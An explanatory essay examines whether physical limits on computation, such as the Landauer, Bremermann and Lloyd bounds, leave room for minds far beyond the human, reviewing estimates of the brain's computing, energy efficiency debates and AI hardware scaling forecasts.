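# Do the physical limits of computation leave room for minds far beyond the human?

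## The claim, and how much computing a human brain does

The physical limits of computation are the bounds that the laws of physics set on how fast a machine can process information, how much it can store, and how much energy it must use. Physicists and engineers have studied them since the 1960s, mainly to learn how far computers can improve. A few writers also argue that the human brain, which weighs about 1.5 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, is far from the limits physics sets for an object of that weight and power. If they are right, and thinking is a kind of computing, physics leaves room for minds far beyond the human.

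Getting from the physics to the minds takes four premises:

1. Physics allows far more computing per joule of energy and per kilogram of matter than the brain does.
2. Machines can use much of that room.
3. A very large computer can work as one mind.
4. More computing gives more intelligence.

Any of these could be false even if the others are true. They also rest on different kinds of evidence. The first concerns absolute bounds, which hold for every possible machine, while the second concerns engineering, or what a particular kind of device could achieve. Many of the authors below also predict dates, but a wrong date would not make the physics wrong.

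### Who makes the claim

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the argument much of its present form in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from the book, describes a person who moves their mind into a computer, finds a control labelled "speed", and turns it up until they think a thousand times faster. Moravec expects a millionfold speedup on a neutron star, where nuclear reactions would do the work that chemical reactions do in a brain. The article ends with a civilisation spreading out from the sun and perhaps turning the universe into "an extended thinking entity". This is the most ambitious version of the third premise, and Moravec offers no argument for it.

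Three years later, Moravec (1992) quantified the idea in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. He guesses that encoding the equivalent of a human brain would take under 10^15 bits, and allows a thousand times more for a simulated body and its surroundings. A city of a million people would then take 10^24 bits. At one bit per hundred atoms, the solar system's 10^56 atoms could hold 10^30 such cities. This calculation concerns storage and many human-sized minds, though, and needs neither the third premise nor the fourth. Moravec also predicts "disembodied superminds", whose affairs would be to ours as ours are to those of bacteria, but the calculation doesn't support that prediction.

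Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, takes a similar view in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expects intelligence to reorganise ordinary matter into computronium, a hypothetical material that computes as much as physics permits, and to spread until the universe "wakes up".

The largest numbers come from Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent most of the 1990s trying to build artificial brains in Japan. He calls a machine vastly above the human level an artilect, short for artificial intellect. His book manuscript *The Artilect War*, which he was writing in 2001, extrapolates the shrinking of electronic components to one bit per atom by about 2020. An object the size of an apple would then hold nearly 10^24 bits, and an asteroid 10^40. If simulating one neuron took a trillion bits, which he thinks may be more than necessary, a single asteroid would have room for 10^18 human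 brains. De Garis writes that circuits this dense would explode without reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so escapes the minimum heat that erasure releases.

He assumes that each atom can flip its bit once per femtosecond, or 10^15 times a second. His results are not quite consistent. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001) gives an asteroid-sized artilect 10^55 bit flips a second, but it also puts 10^36 atoms in the asteroid, which would make the figure 10^51. The manuscript's 10^40 atoms do give 10^55. A later conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*, gives 10^52 for the asteroid and 10^40 for a handheld device. He compares these figures with 10^16 bits a second for a brain, which he gets by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and by at most 10 bits a second per connection.

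An error of a few orders of magnitude would not affect his argument. An asteroid 200 kilometres across would contain roughly 10^44 atoms, so his figure is too low for one "hundreds of kilometers" across. His assumptions are more doubtful. He assumes that every atom works as a switch, that none serve as wiring or supports, and that the computer produces no heat. This is a sketch of what physics might allow, without a design for building it, and by the end of 2020 no chip stored a bit on each of its atoms.

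The claim also requires a step from bit flips to minds. The conference paper promises to prove that an artilect's mind would exceed a human one by a factor of "trillions of trillions", but it calculates a ratio of bit rates and then adds the condition "if the artilect can be made intelligent". De Garis had been more careful in 2001, when he granted that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence" and called them prerequisites.

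De Garis later turned to computing at a smaller scale, that of the atomic nucleus, about 10^-15 metres across. In *Femtotech*, De Garis (2011) searches the theory of quarks and gluons, the particles that make up protons and neutrons and hold them together, for two-state systems that could serve as bits and interactions that could serve as NOT, OR and AND gates, which can be combined to build any other logic gate. The gain over nanotechnology would be a factor of 10^24. Centauri Dreams (2014), a blog on interstellar exploration, attributes 10^18 of this to packing components a million times closer in each direction and 10^6 to the shorter distance between them. One reader of the blog objected that nuclear interactions involve far more energy than those in present computers, so such a machine might run fast but give off a lot of heat. De Garis claims only that the properties of quarks and gluons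 allow such computing "in principle", and matching gates to particles would still be far from building a device.

He also predicts a political split between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who would rather fight than accept the risk of extermination. He expects the resulting war, late this century, to kill billions of people.

In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the more sober comparison, between the components of brains and computers. Neurons fire up to about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres a second, while light, which can carry signals between processors, travels at 300 million metres a second.

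Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same contrast in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Transistors switch billions of times a second, and they put the fastest neurons at about a hundred. If simulating one neural pulse took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, then at a billion operations a second each simulated neuron could pulse a million times a second, and a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The thousand operations cover only passing on a pulse, not deciding whether the neuron should fire. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no agreed count for that decision, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in sequence.

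Comparisons of this kind measure how quickly one step can follow another, not how many steps have to happen at once. The brain does a great many at once, with some 10^11 neurons working in parallel. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person has to do 10,000 times as much computing per second as the brain, so the argument depends on an estimate of how much the brain does.

### The unit

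The usual unit is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A chip needs a long series of simpler logical steps to do this, so one operation involves much more than a bit flip. De Garis's 10^16 bits per second is therefore not equivalent to 10^16 FLOP/s.

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the fullest review of the brain in these terms. He wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He warns that FLOP/s are only one of several resources, and often not the scarce one. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all its connections, so his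 program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith's figures assume a machine with enough memory and fast enough internal links to keep its arithmetic units busy.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's estimate begins with a part of the nervous system that scientists understand fairly well. The retina is a sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, half a millimetre thick and less than a centimetre square. About a million fibres run from it to the brain, and each one reports on a single patch of the image, signalling differences of light across space or over time. Robot-vision programs detect edges and motion too, so they supply an exchange rate between tissue and computer instructions. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasons as follows:

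1. A program needs about 100 instructions for one edge or motion detection.
2. A million fibres make a million detections per image, which comes to 10^8 instructions.
3. The retina gets through about ten images a second, so it does the work of 10^9 instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it does the work of 10^14.

(An instruction is not exactly a floating-point operation, but at this level of precision the difference is small.)

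Most of the uncertainty is in step four. In *After Life*, Moravec started from the same 10^9 for the retina and arrived at 10^13 for the brain. He noted that the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small, and he settled on a "compromise factor of 10,000". In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, he scaled by weight instead, which gives a factor of 75,000. Scaling by neuron count alone would have given 10^12 for the brain.

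Moravec offers a weak cross-check of his figure for a brain, using Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue worked at the equivalent of 3×10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, though he adds in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his 1998 book *Robot*, that "hardly anyone else" could. The check is weak because nobody has measured what share of a brain goes into a chess game, and a thirtieth is just the share that makes the two numbers agree.

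Carlsmith points out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates movement, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and adapts to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict the firing of its output cells use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. The factor for scaling from retina to brain ranges from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one scales by mass, volume, neurons, connections or energy. Multiplying by this factor gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain from Moravec's figure, and 10^16 to 10^20 from the neural networks. Carlsmith puts little weight on the higher range, because nobody has shown that doing what the retina does requires networks that large.

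Moravec also forecast that cheap machines would reach his figure in the 2020s. On raw arithmetic he was close, since a graphics chip costing about $10,000 in 2020 could perform up to 10^14 FLOP/s. In a written exchange over the paper, Hanson and Moravec (1998) argued about whether hardware sets the pace of AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether the paper implied that research would speed up if a few people got supercomputers and everyone else was fired.

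### Counting the brain's parts

A different approach starts from the brain's tissue. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked what it would take to run an emulation, a software copy of a particular brain that behaves as the original would. Their answer depends on how closely the copy has to follow the biology.

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
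| Populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| Electrical currents within each neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10^25 |
| Single molecules, moving at random | 10^43 |

Most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap guessed that the right level lay somewhere in the middle three rows, which still span seven orders of magnitude. The bottom row shows how wasteful a simulation can get more than it shows what a brain achieves. Simulating a pocket calculator molecule by molecule would also take a supercomputer, even though the calculator only does sums.

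Carlsmith instead estimated how much computation would be enough to perform the tasks a brain performs, whether or not the machine resembles a brain inside. Of his four methods, he most trusts the mechanistic method. It also counts parts, but includes only the signals that cells send one another, because he reasons that whatever happens inside a cell matters to behaviour only if it changes those signals. He sets out the arithmetic in a companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, then 10^13 to 10^15 pulses cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each pulse, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling whether each of the 10^11 neurons fires, at between 100 and a million FLOP/s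 per neuron, happens to give the same range. Carlsmith thinks that this range plausibly covers learning too, and that slower or less precise forms of signalling would add little.

This estimate could be too low. Extrapolating from one very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would give about 10^21 for the brain. The estimate could also be too high, because neurons are noisy and often redundant, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger.

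His functional method, like Moravec's, starts from a task that computers already do and scales up to the whole brain. Besides the retina, he applies it to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image classifier uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people recognise roughly ten pictures a second, so matching them would take about 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so simple scaling would put the whole brain at only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex does far more than sort pictures into a thousand categories, and the classifiers make errors that people do not, so the estimate needs an upward correction of unknown size.

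The limit method divides the brain's power supply by the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release. On 20 watts, a brain could erase at most about 7×10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP in an equivalent computation erased at least one bit, the brain could do no more than about 7×10^21 FLOPs a second. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, though several of the experts he spoke to were quite confident in such arguments.

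He treats communication only briefly. In 2015, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, had estimated the brain's communication in traversed edges per second, a benchmark of how fast a computer passes messages along the links of a network. The group counted each pulse at a synapse as one message and got roughly 2×10^13 to 6×10^14 messages a second for the brain. Supercomputers that pass messages at that rate tend to perform about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Applying that figure to the brain assumes that it has the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as a supercomputer, and nobody knows whether it does.

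Overall, Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent. He notes that he is not a neuroscientist, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates.

### Why the answers differ, and when it matters

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Moravec estimated the computing needed for efficient programs that imitate what a thousand or so neurons do together, and he said that his figure of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron was probably too small to simulate a real one. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to simulate the neurons themselves. Carlsmith compares the problem to that of someone who wants to build a bridge out of bricks and can study only one existing bridge,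 made of steel. They might work out that 100,000 bricks would do the same job without learning the smallest number that would, and asking how many bricks the steel bridge "equals" has no clear answer. Similarly, his 10^15 is an amount that probably suffices, though a cleverer design might need much less.

For some physical limits, this uncertainty doesn't matter. Bremermann's limit, a bound on processing speed per unit of mass, is about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17 FLOP/s, and with a generous ten thousand bit operations per FLOP, the brain is some 29 orders of magnitude below that limit. Changing the estimate for the brain by four orders of magnitude in either direction would not affect the argument.

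The limit set by heat is much closer to what the brain does. Twenty watts could erase at most 7×10^21 bits a second. At one erased bit per FLOP, the headroom (the ratio of what the limit allows to what the brain achieves) is almost nine orders of magnitude if the brain does 10^13 FLOP/s and less than five if it does 10^17. Real chips erase far more than one bit per operation, which reduces both figures. An emulation that had to follow the currents inside every neuron, at 10^22 FLOP/s, would release at least 30 watts of heat even at one bit per operation, which is more than the brain's power supply.

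## How far brains and chips are from the limit set by heat

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the least heat that erasing one bit can release, now called the Landauer limit. It equals kT ln 2, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the limit is about 3×10^-21 joules.

The argument relies on the fact that, at the smallest scale, two different states of the world never turn into the same state. Erasing a memory cell sets it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before, so the difference between the two cases must survive outside the memory. It ends up in the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits all the time. For example, a program that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum loses information about which numbers it added.

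For fifty years the minimum heat from erasing a bit was too small to measure. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reports the first measurement, in which physicists used a laser to hold a tiny bead in one of two neighbouring wells and tracked it as it flipped between them. TU Delft's *Challenging the physical limits of a computation* (2018) describes a bit stored in a single magnetic molecule. The experimenters ran it at the Landauer limit and found that they could speed it up while staying close to that limit.

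### Computing without erasing

Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, worked out in 1973 how a reversible computer could escape this limit. The computer keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, and then runs the program backwards until the record is blank again. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* lists decades of later work on the trade-off between the extra time and memory this takes.

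The limit can be only partly avoided. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows that a machine can record any amount of information with almost no heat as long as it is supplied with blank memory. But blank memory is itself a resource, and the limit applies again once the machine has to reuse its memory. Correcting errors also produces heat, because the errors have to be erased.

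Reversible hardware is slow as well. A signal in a chip is a charge on a wire, and a present-day chip discharges the wire and turns the energy into heat. If a circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually, most of the energy flows back to the supply, and the heat from each operation is roughly in inverse proportion to the time it takes. A circuit that runs ten times slower gives off about a tenth as much heat per operation, but it takes ten such circuits to do the same work in the same time.

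Few people have tried to build such machines. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested a silicon chip that recovered part of the energy in its signals, but the chip is still far from a competitive processor. Michael Frank, the engineer most closely associated with the field, comments under *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* that much work remains before these ideas are practical. He adds that many analyses leave out the energy needed to run the control mechanisms, which can be substantial.

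### The size of the gap

Comparing the limit with a brain or a chip requires knowing how many bits a floating-point operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates about ten. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, so it erases 8 bits, plus a few more in the intermediate steps. At the limit, a joule can erase about 3×10^20 bits, which is enough for about 3×10^19 FLOP.

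The brain's figure depends on how much computing it does, for which Carlsmith's range was 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. At 20 watts, that gives:

| | FLOP per joule | Headroom below 3×10^19 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, at 10^13 FLOP/s | 5×10^11 | 6×10^7 |
| Brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 5×10^13 | 6×10^5 |
| Brain, at 10^17 FLOP/s | 5×10^15 | 6×10^3 |
| AI chip in 2025 | 10^13 | 3×10^6 |

On the middle estimate, the brain is nearly six orders of magnitude from the limit set by heat, and a chip is within a factor of five of the brain.

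The brain's distance from the limit depends heavily on what counts as its computation. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, considers two extremes. If each synapse does as much computation as a detailed model of its electrical currents, the brain uses about 17 times the minimum energy. If we count instead the information that a simple model of neurons loses as it runs, about one bit per pulse, erasing it would take less than a billionth of a watt, and the brain uses about eleven orders of magnitude more.

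### The dispute over the brain

The longest argument about this gap took place on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky had said that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, because it pumps thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre to send a signal. Jacob Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that the gap is about one order of magnitude. He cares about its size because it affects how far AI hardware can improve. If the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limit, hardware could keep improving long after machines match the brain. If the brain is close to that limit, machines will catch up just as their own improvement runs out.

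Cannell adds three energy requirements to the Landauer limit. The first is for reliability, because thermal noise will flip a bit unless an energy barrier separates its two states. With a barrier of 0.02 electronvolts, the bit is wrong about half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it is wrong about 1 percent of the time, and errors become rare enough for digital logic only at around 1 electronvolt. The second is for wires. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, and each tile must use the energy for a bit again as the bit passes. The third is for synapses, which he models as devices that multiply using a flow of charged particles. An 8-bit multiplication then needs about 100,000 particles, because the random variation in a smaller flow would obscure the result.

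By this estimate, the brain's wiring needs 0.1 to 1 watt, and its synapses need about the same. Cannell takes the brain's actual consumption as 10 watts, which gives the single order of magnitude between what the brain needs and what it uses.

He uses the same model to explain why neurons are slow. Circuits at the brain's voltages could switch a thousand times faster, but their power use would rise in proportion. A brain-like machine that uses 10 watts at a kilohertz would need about 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz. A gigahertz version the size of a brain would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

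A pseudonymous writer, DaemonicSigil, replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that none of the three additions is a law of physics:

- The energy in a bit's barrier does not have to become heat. A machine can recover most of it when it erases the bit, and only kT ln 2 must go.
- Moving a bit has no minimum cost. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for nothing.
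- Nothing forces a computer to multiply with a flow of particles. Erasing all 16 input bits of a digital 8-bit multiplication costs less than 0.32 electronvolts, against about 6,000 for Cannell's version.

The last figure is close to Forethought's, since ten erasures come to about 0.2 electronvolts.

Cannell answered that he had only ever meant conventional computing, in which the energy of each signal turns into heat, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. He also objected that a real multiplier contains many switches and wires, which the 0.32 figure leaves out. He wanted to rebut a particular scenario, in which an AI running on ordinary chips quickly makes itself vastly more efficient, and he thought he could do so without showing that no future technology could beat the brain. Other commenters thought his broader conclusions needed that stronger claim, because an AI clever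 enough to be dangerous might also design better hardware.

Whether a bit can be erased both reliably and with little energy stayed an open question. Cannell thought the Landauer limit held only for erasures that take forever or fail half the time. DaemonicSigil's second post, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, simulates a method meant to avoid this problem. A particle stores the bit by being in one of two states, and an energy barrier keeps it from switching. The barrier has to be high only while the bit matters, so the machine first lowers it slowly and then erases the unprotected bit. Erasing with an error rate of 10^-15 used 0.81 kT on average, slightly above the limit of 0.69 kT. Landauer's model, which pushes the particle over the barrier, used about 20 kT. The low-energy method took roughly 1,200 times as long as a particle typically needs to hop between states. Cannell objected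 that lowering the barrier must itself use up a bit. DaemonicSigil replied that the barrier moves the same way every time, so its motion carries no information.

Both sides had cited Frank, and Cannell quoted him as saying that any reliable irreversible device must dissipate about 1 electronvolt per operation, whatever its technology. Frank then joined the discussion and explained that he had meant conventional designs, which throw the signal energy away. He said that more complicated procedures can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, though they generally take longer. So DaemonicSigil is right about the physics, and Cannell's 1 electronvolt is an engineering limit on machines that throw the signal energy away, which include every brain and nearly every chip.

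His account of wires is weaker even within that class. A transistor needs about half a volt to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire can be distinguished from noise at less than a thousandth of a volt. Chips use the higher voltage for both because the signal has to switch the transistor at the end of the wire. Since the energy rises with the square of the voltage, wires use several hundred thousand times more energy than they need to. Engineers have proposed tiny voltage converters and mechanical switches that would let wires run at the lower voltage, but nobody has got them to work on a commercial chip.

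A reader later offered prizes for checking Cannell's argument. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names four winners, who received $150 each, with some of the prize money coming from Cannell. One was DaemonicSigil. Another, spxtr, calculated that the losses in an ordinary coaxial cable are below Cannell's minimum for wires. Cannell replied that he had been describing the wires inside chips, not proposing a minimum for every kind of cable. The organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it during the contest. He thought the tile model "seems likely invalid", though he still found much of what Cannell wrote about design trade-offs sensible. He said he judged as a layman, so the result adds little to the arguments.

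Several readers doubted that the answer mattered. One points out, in the thread under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, that a machine could use a thousand times the brain's power and still be affordable to run. That much power, 20 kilowatts, costs about two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell's figure of 10 kilowatts for a megahertz brain is about what one data-centre rack draws. Even if he is right about everything else, builders could easily afford the electricity for a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, though they would have to spread it out enough to cool it.

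### How much room chips have left

For decades chips got faster without getting hotter. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that when a transistor shrinks, its voltage and current can shrink too, so a chip packed with smaller transistors gives off no more heat per square millimetre. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2005 because at lower voltages thermal noise lets current leak through transistors that are supposed to be off. Transistors went on shrinking, but clock speeds have risen little since.

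Shrinking transistors has also cut the energy needed for arithmetic much more than the energy needed to move data. In Cannell's example, a network the size of a brain has about 10^15 bits of connection strengths, and on a graphics chip the memory sits about 3 centimetres from the processor. Reading all the strengths once takes nearly 3,000 joules, so reading them a hundred times a second takes about 300 kilowatts. The brain stores each strength in the synapse that uses it, so it avoids using most of this energy.

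How much further chips can improve depends on which limit applies. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, that present chip technology could become about 200 times more efficient, reaching 2×10^15 FLOP per joule. Cannell similarly estimated that the chips of 2021 could improve by one to two orders of magnitude. Using his 1 electronvolt per bit in Forethought's calculation gives a ceiling for conventional computing of about 6×10^17 FLOP per joule, not counting the energy used by wires. Only machines that recover their signal energy could gain the remaining factor of 50, up to 3×10^19, and anything beyond that requires reversible computing. In a separate post, Sandberg extrapolated the trend in efficiency, which was then doubling about every 1.6 years, and projected that it would reach the Landauer limit around 2048. At that rate, Epoch's 200-fold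 improvement would take about twelve years.

The best-known design for a computer beyond present technology is in K. Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992). Drexler calculated that computers made of molecular rods, which slide and block one another, could carry out 10^16 instructions per joule. Each gate would dissipate less than 10^-21 joules, which is below the Landauer limit and possible only because the logic is largely reversible. The two figures are consistent if each instruction takes about 100,000 gate operations. If an instruction counts as one FLOP, the machine would be a thousand times as energy-efficient as a chip in 2025. Cannell doubts that reversible computing will arrive soon but ranks mechanical logic among the best proposals for it. Nobody has built such a computer or the tools to assemble one. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that no tool could place atoms one at a time,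 as Drexler's plans seemed to require, because the tool's own atoms would be too bulky and too sticky. Drexler answered that his assemblers would guide chemical reactions and would not need to pick up single atoms.

Besides making chips more efficient, we can get more computing by building more of them. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025. Raising that share a hundredfold, and the world's energy supply 3,000-fold with solar power on Earth, would give five more orders of magnitude of computing. These figures describe what sunlight could support, without a date for reaching it.

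Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) gives a central estimate of 2×10^29 FLOP for the largest single training run that the available power would allow by the end of the decade. That is roughly 10,000 times the training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Chip production would allow a run a few times larger, and latency, the time signals take to pass between chips, would not limit training runs until about 3×10^31 FLOP. In this analysis, the tightest constraints are how fast people can build power stations and factories.

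### Energy as an argument against superintelligence

In *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue that energy rules out superintelligence on present hardware, though not in principle. They multiply four numbers: the power a brain uses, how many times less efficient computers are, the number of people the machine must outthink, and the margin by which it must do so. They take the second number from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Its computers drew 270 kilowatts and needed more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons.

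If we scale this up to a human brain and correct for the slowness, computers are 2.7×10^14 times less efficient than brains. A machine three times as capable as 8 million people would then need about 8×10^22 watts. In the optimistic case, the machine has to beat only one person, and skipping some of the biology cuts the power needed by another factor of a thousand. It would still need 10^13 watts, about eight times the generating capacity of the United States.

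The paper multiplies by 3×10^5 seconds where it should use about 3×10^4, the number of seconds in eight hours. Correcting this lowers the optimistic case to 10^12 watts, a little below American generating capacity. The larger problem is that Stiefel and Coggan estimate the power needed to simulate cells and then assume that intelligence must need as much. They say explicitly that they do not count clever programs as solutions. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, a chip in 2025 would use 100 watts for the arithmetic. Adding Cannell's 300 kilowatts for moving the data still gives a total millions of times lower than the corrected figure.

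Sandberg had already answered a very similar argument. The physicist Lawrence Krauss had claimed that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg replied that estimating the energy from an assumed number of brain operations "will give you any answer you want". One well-known model of a neuron needs 1,200 FLOP for each simulated millisecond, while another reproduces much the same behaviour with 13. Specialised chips can save another order of magnitude or two. A computer can also do some tasks far more directly than a person, who might take an hour to sort a list of a thousand items.

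### Whether scaling is about to stop

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that steady progress in AI takes exponentially more computing, which better chips used to make affordable. He thinks that graphics chips peaked in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, makers have relied on one-time gains, such as using faster memory and shortening numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. In December 2025 he estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

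Dettmers also argues that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not take in enough food to support a larger brain. That limit comes from digestion, so it does not apply to a machine that runs on electricity.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied a week later in the company's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025). He argues that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs use about 20 percent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running the finished models often uses less than 10 percent. He also points out that the models of the time had been trained on older chips. Dettmers and Fu debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast.

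Fu's and Dettmers's figures are compatible. Perfect use of the chips would speed up training fivefold, and NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that training is 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Together these gains give the order of magnitude Fu promises, but neither can be repeated, which is Dettmers's point. His date is harder to defend, because energy efficiency has risen about thirtyfold since 2018, from about 3×10^11 FLOP per joule for a leading chip to Forethought's figure of 10^13 for 2025. Shorter numbers explain perhaps a factor of four of that rise.

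The first of Dettmers's two years is now over. AI models improved greatly during 2026, and the plateau he thought he saw at the end of 2025 did not come. Better algorithms account for part of the improvement, so it does not by itself show that hardware kept pace. But the supply of computing seems to have kept growing too. One estimate in the discussion of *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, based on contracts and interviews, has Anthropic's computing power roughly tripling each year, from more than 1 gigawatt at the end of 2025 to about 3 at the end of 2026 and 10 at the end of 2027. Such growth comes mostly from buying more chips and power, and its cost rises about as steeply as Dettmers said it would. His later date, December 2027, has not yet arrived.

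## Limits on speed and size, from a kilogram of matter to a star

Reversible computing can avoid most of the Landauer limit, but quantum mechanics sets a separate speed limit that also applies to reversible machines.

### How fast a kilogram can compute

Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, proposed the limit that bears his name as a conjecture about every machine and organism. The simplest way to derive it takes three steps:

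1. A mass M contains energy Mc², where c is the speed of light.
2. In quantum mechanics, an energy E corresponds to an oscillation with frequency E/h, where h is Planck's constant.
3. If each oscillation carries at most one bit, the mass can process at most Mc²/h bits per second.

For one kilogram, c²/h comes to 1.4×10^50 bits per second. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, counted every bit that moves through any channel in the machine, including traffic between the processor and the memory.

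Bremermann used the limit to show that trying every possibility fails on large problems. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for ten billion years, would process fewer than 10^93 bits. A problem with 310 yes-or-no choices has more combinations than that. He concluded that such problems need clever methods, because no amount of hardware will be enough.

His derivation was weaker than his conclusion. He took a formula for the capacity of a noisy communication channel and replaced the energy of the noise with the quantum uncertainty in energy. *Quantum speed limits and the maximal rate of information production* (2019) rejects that step as unsound and derives an equivalent bound from the quantum speed limit, the least time a quantum system needs to change into a clearly different state.

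In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd asked what a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop" could do if physics were the only constraint. The quantum speed limit allows a system with energy E to perform at most 2E/πħ logical operations per second, where ħ is h/2π. A kilogram contains 9×10^16 joules, which allows 5.4×10^50 operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more logic gates doesn't raise the total, because each gate then runs more slowly.

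The laptop's memory depends on how many different states a kilogram of matter in a litre can take. Lloyd estimates about 2×10^31 bits, but using all of them means turning the whole kilogram into radiation at nearly 10^9 kelvin, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting errors would also produce heat, and the laptop could shed it through its surface only if it made fewer than one error in 10^10 operations. Even then it would give off 4×10^26 watts, about as much as the sun.

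The bound rules out anything faster, but it gives no reason to expect a device anywhere near it. Lloyd writes that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach these limits. Some laboratory quantum gates already run at the speed limit for the energy they use, but that energy is a minute fraction of the energy in their mass. For ordinary matter, Lloyd assumes one bit per atomic nucleus and 10^15 operations per bit per second, much as de Garis does, and gets 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram. This figure is ten orders of magnitude below the bound, and it is still not a design for a computer. Reading out even 10^23 bits at 10^12 bits per second would take more than 3,000 years.

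In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same physics to the whole universe. He finds that it can have performed at most 10^120 operations since it began, on 10^90 bits if we leave gravity out. That many operations is about the number of combinations of 400 yes-or-no choices, so an exhaustive search using the whole universe could handle only about 90 more choices than one using Bremermann's Earth-sized computer.

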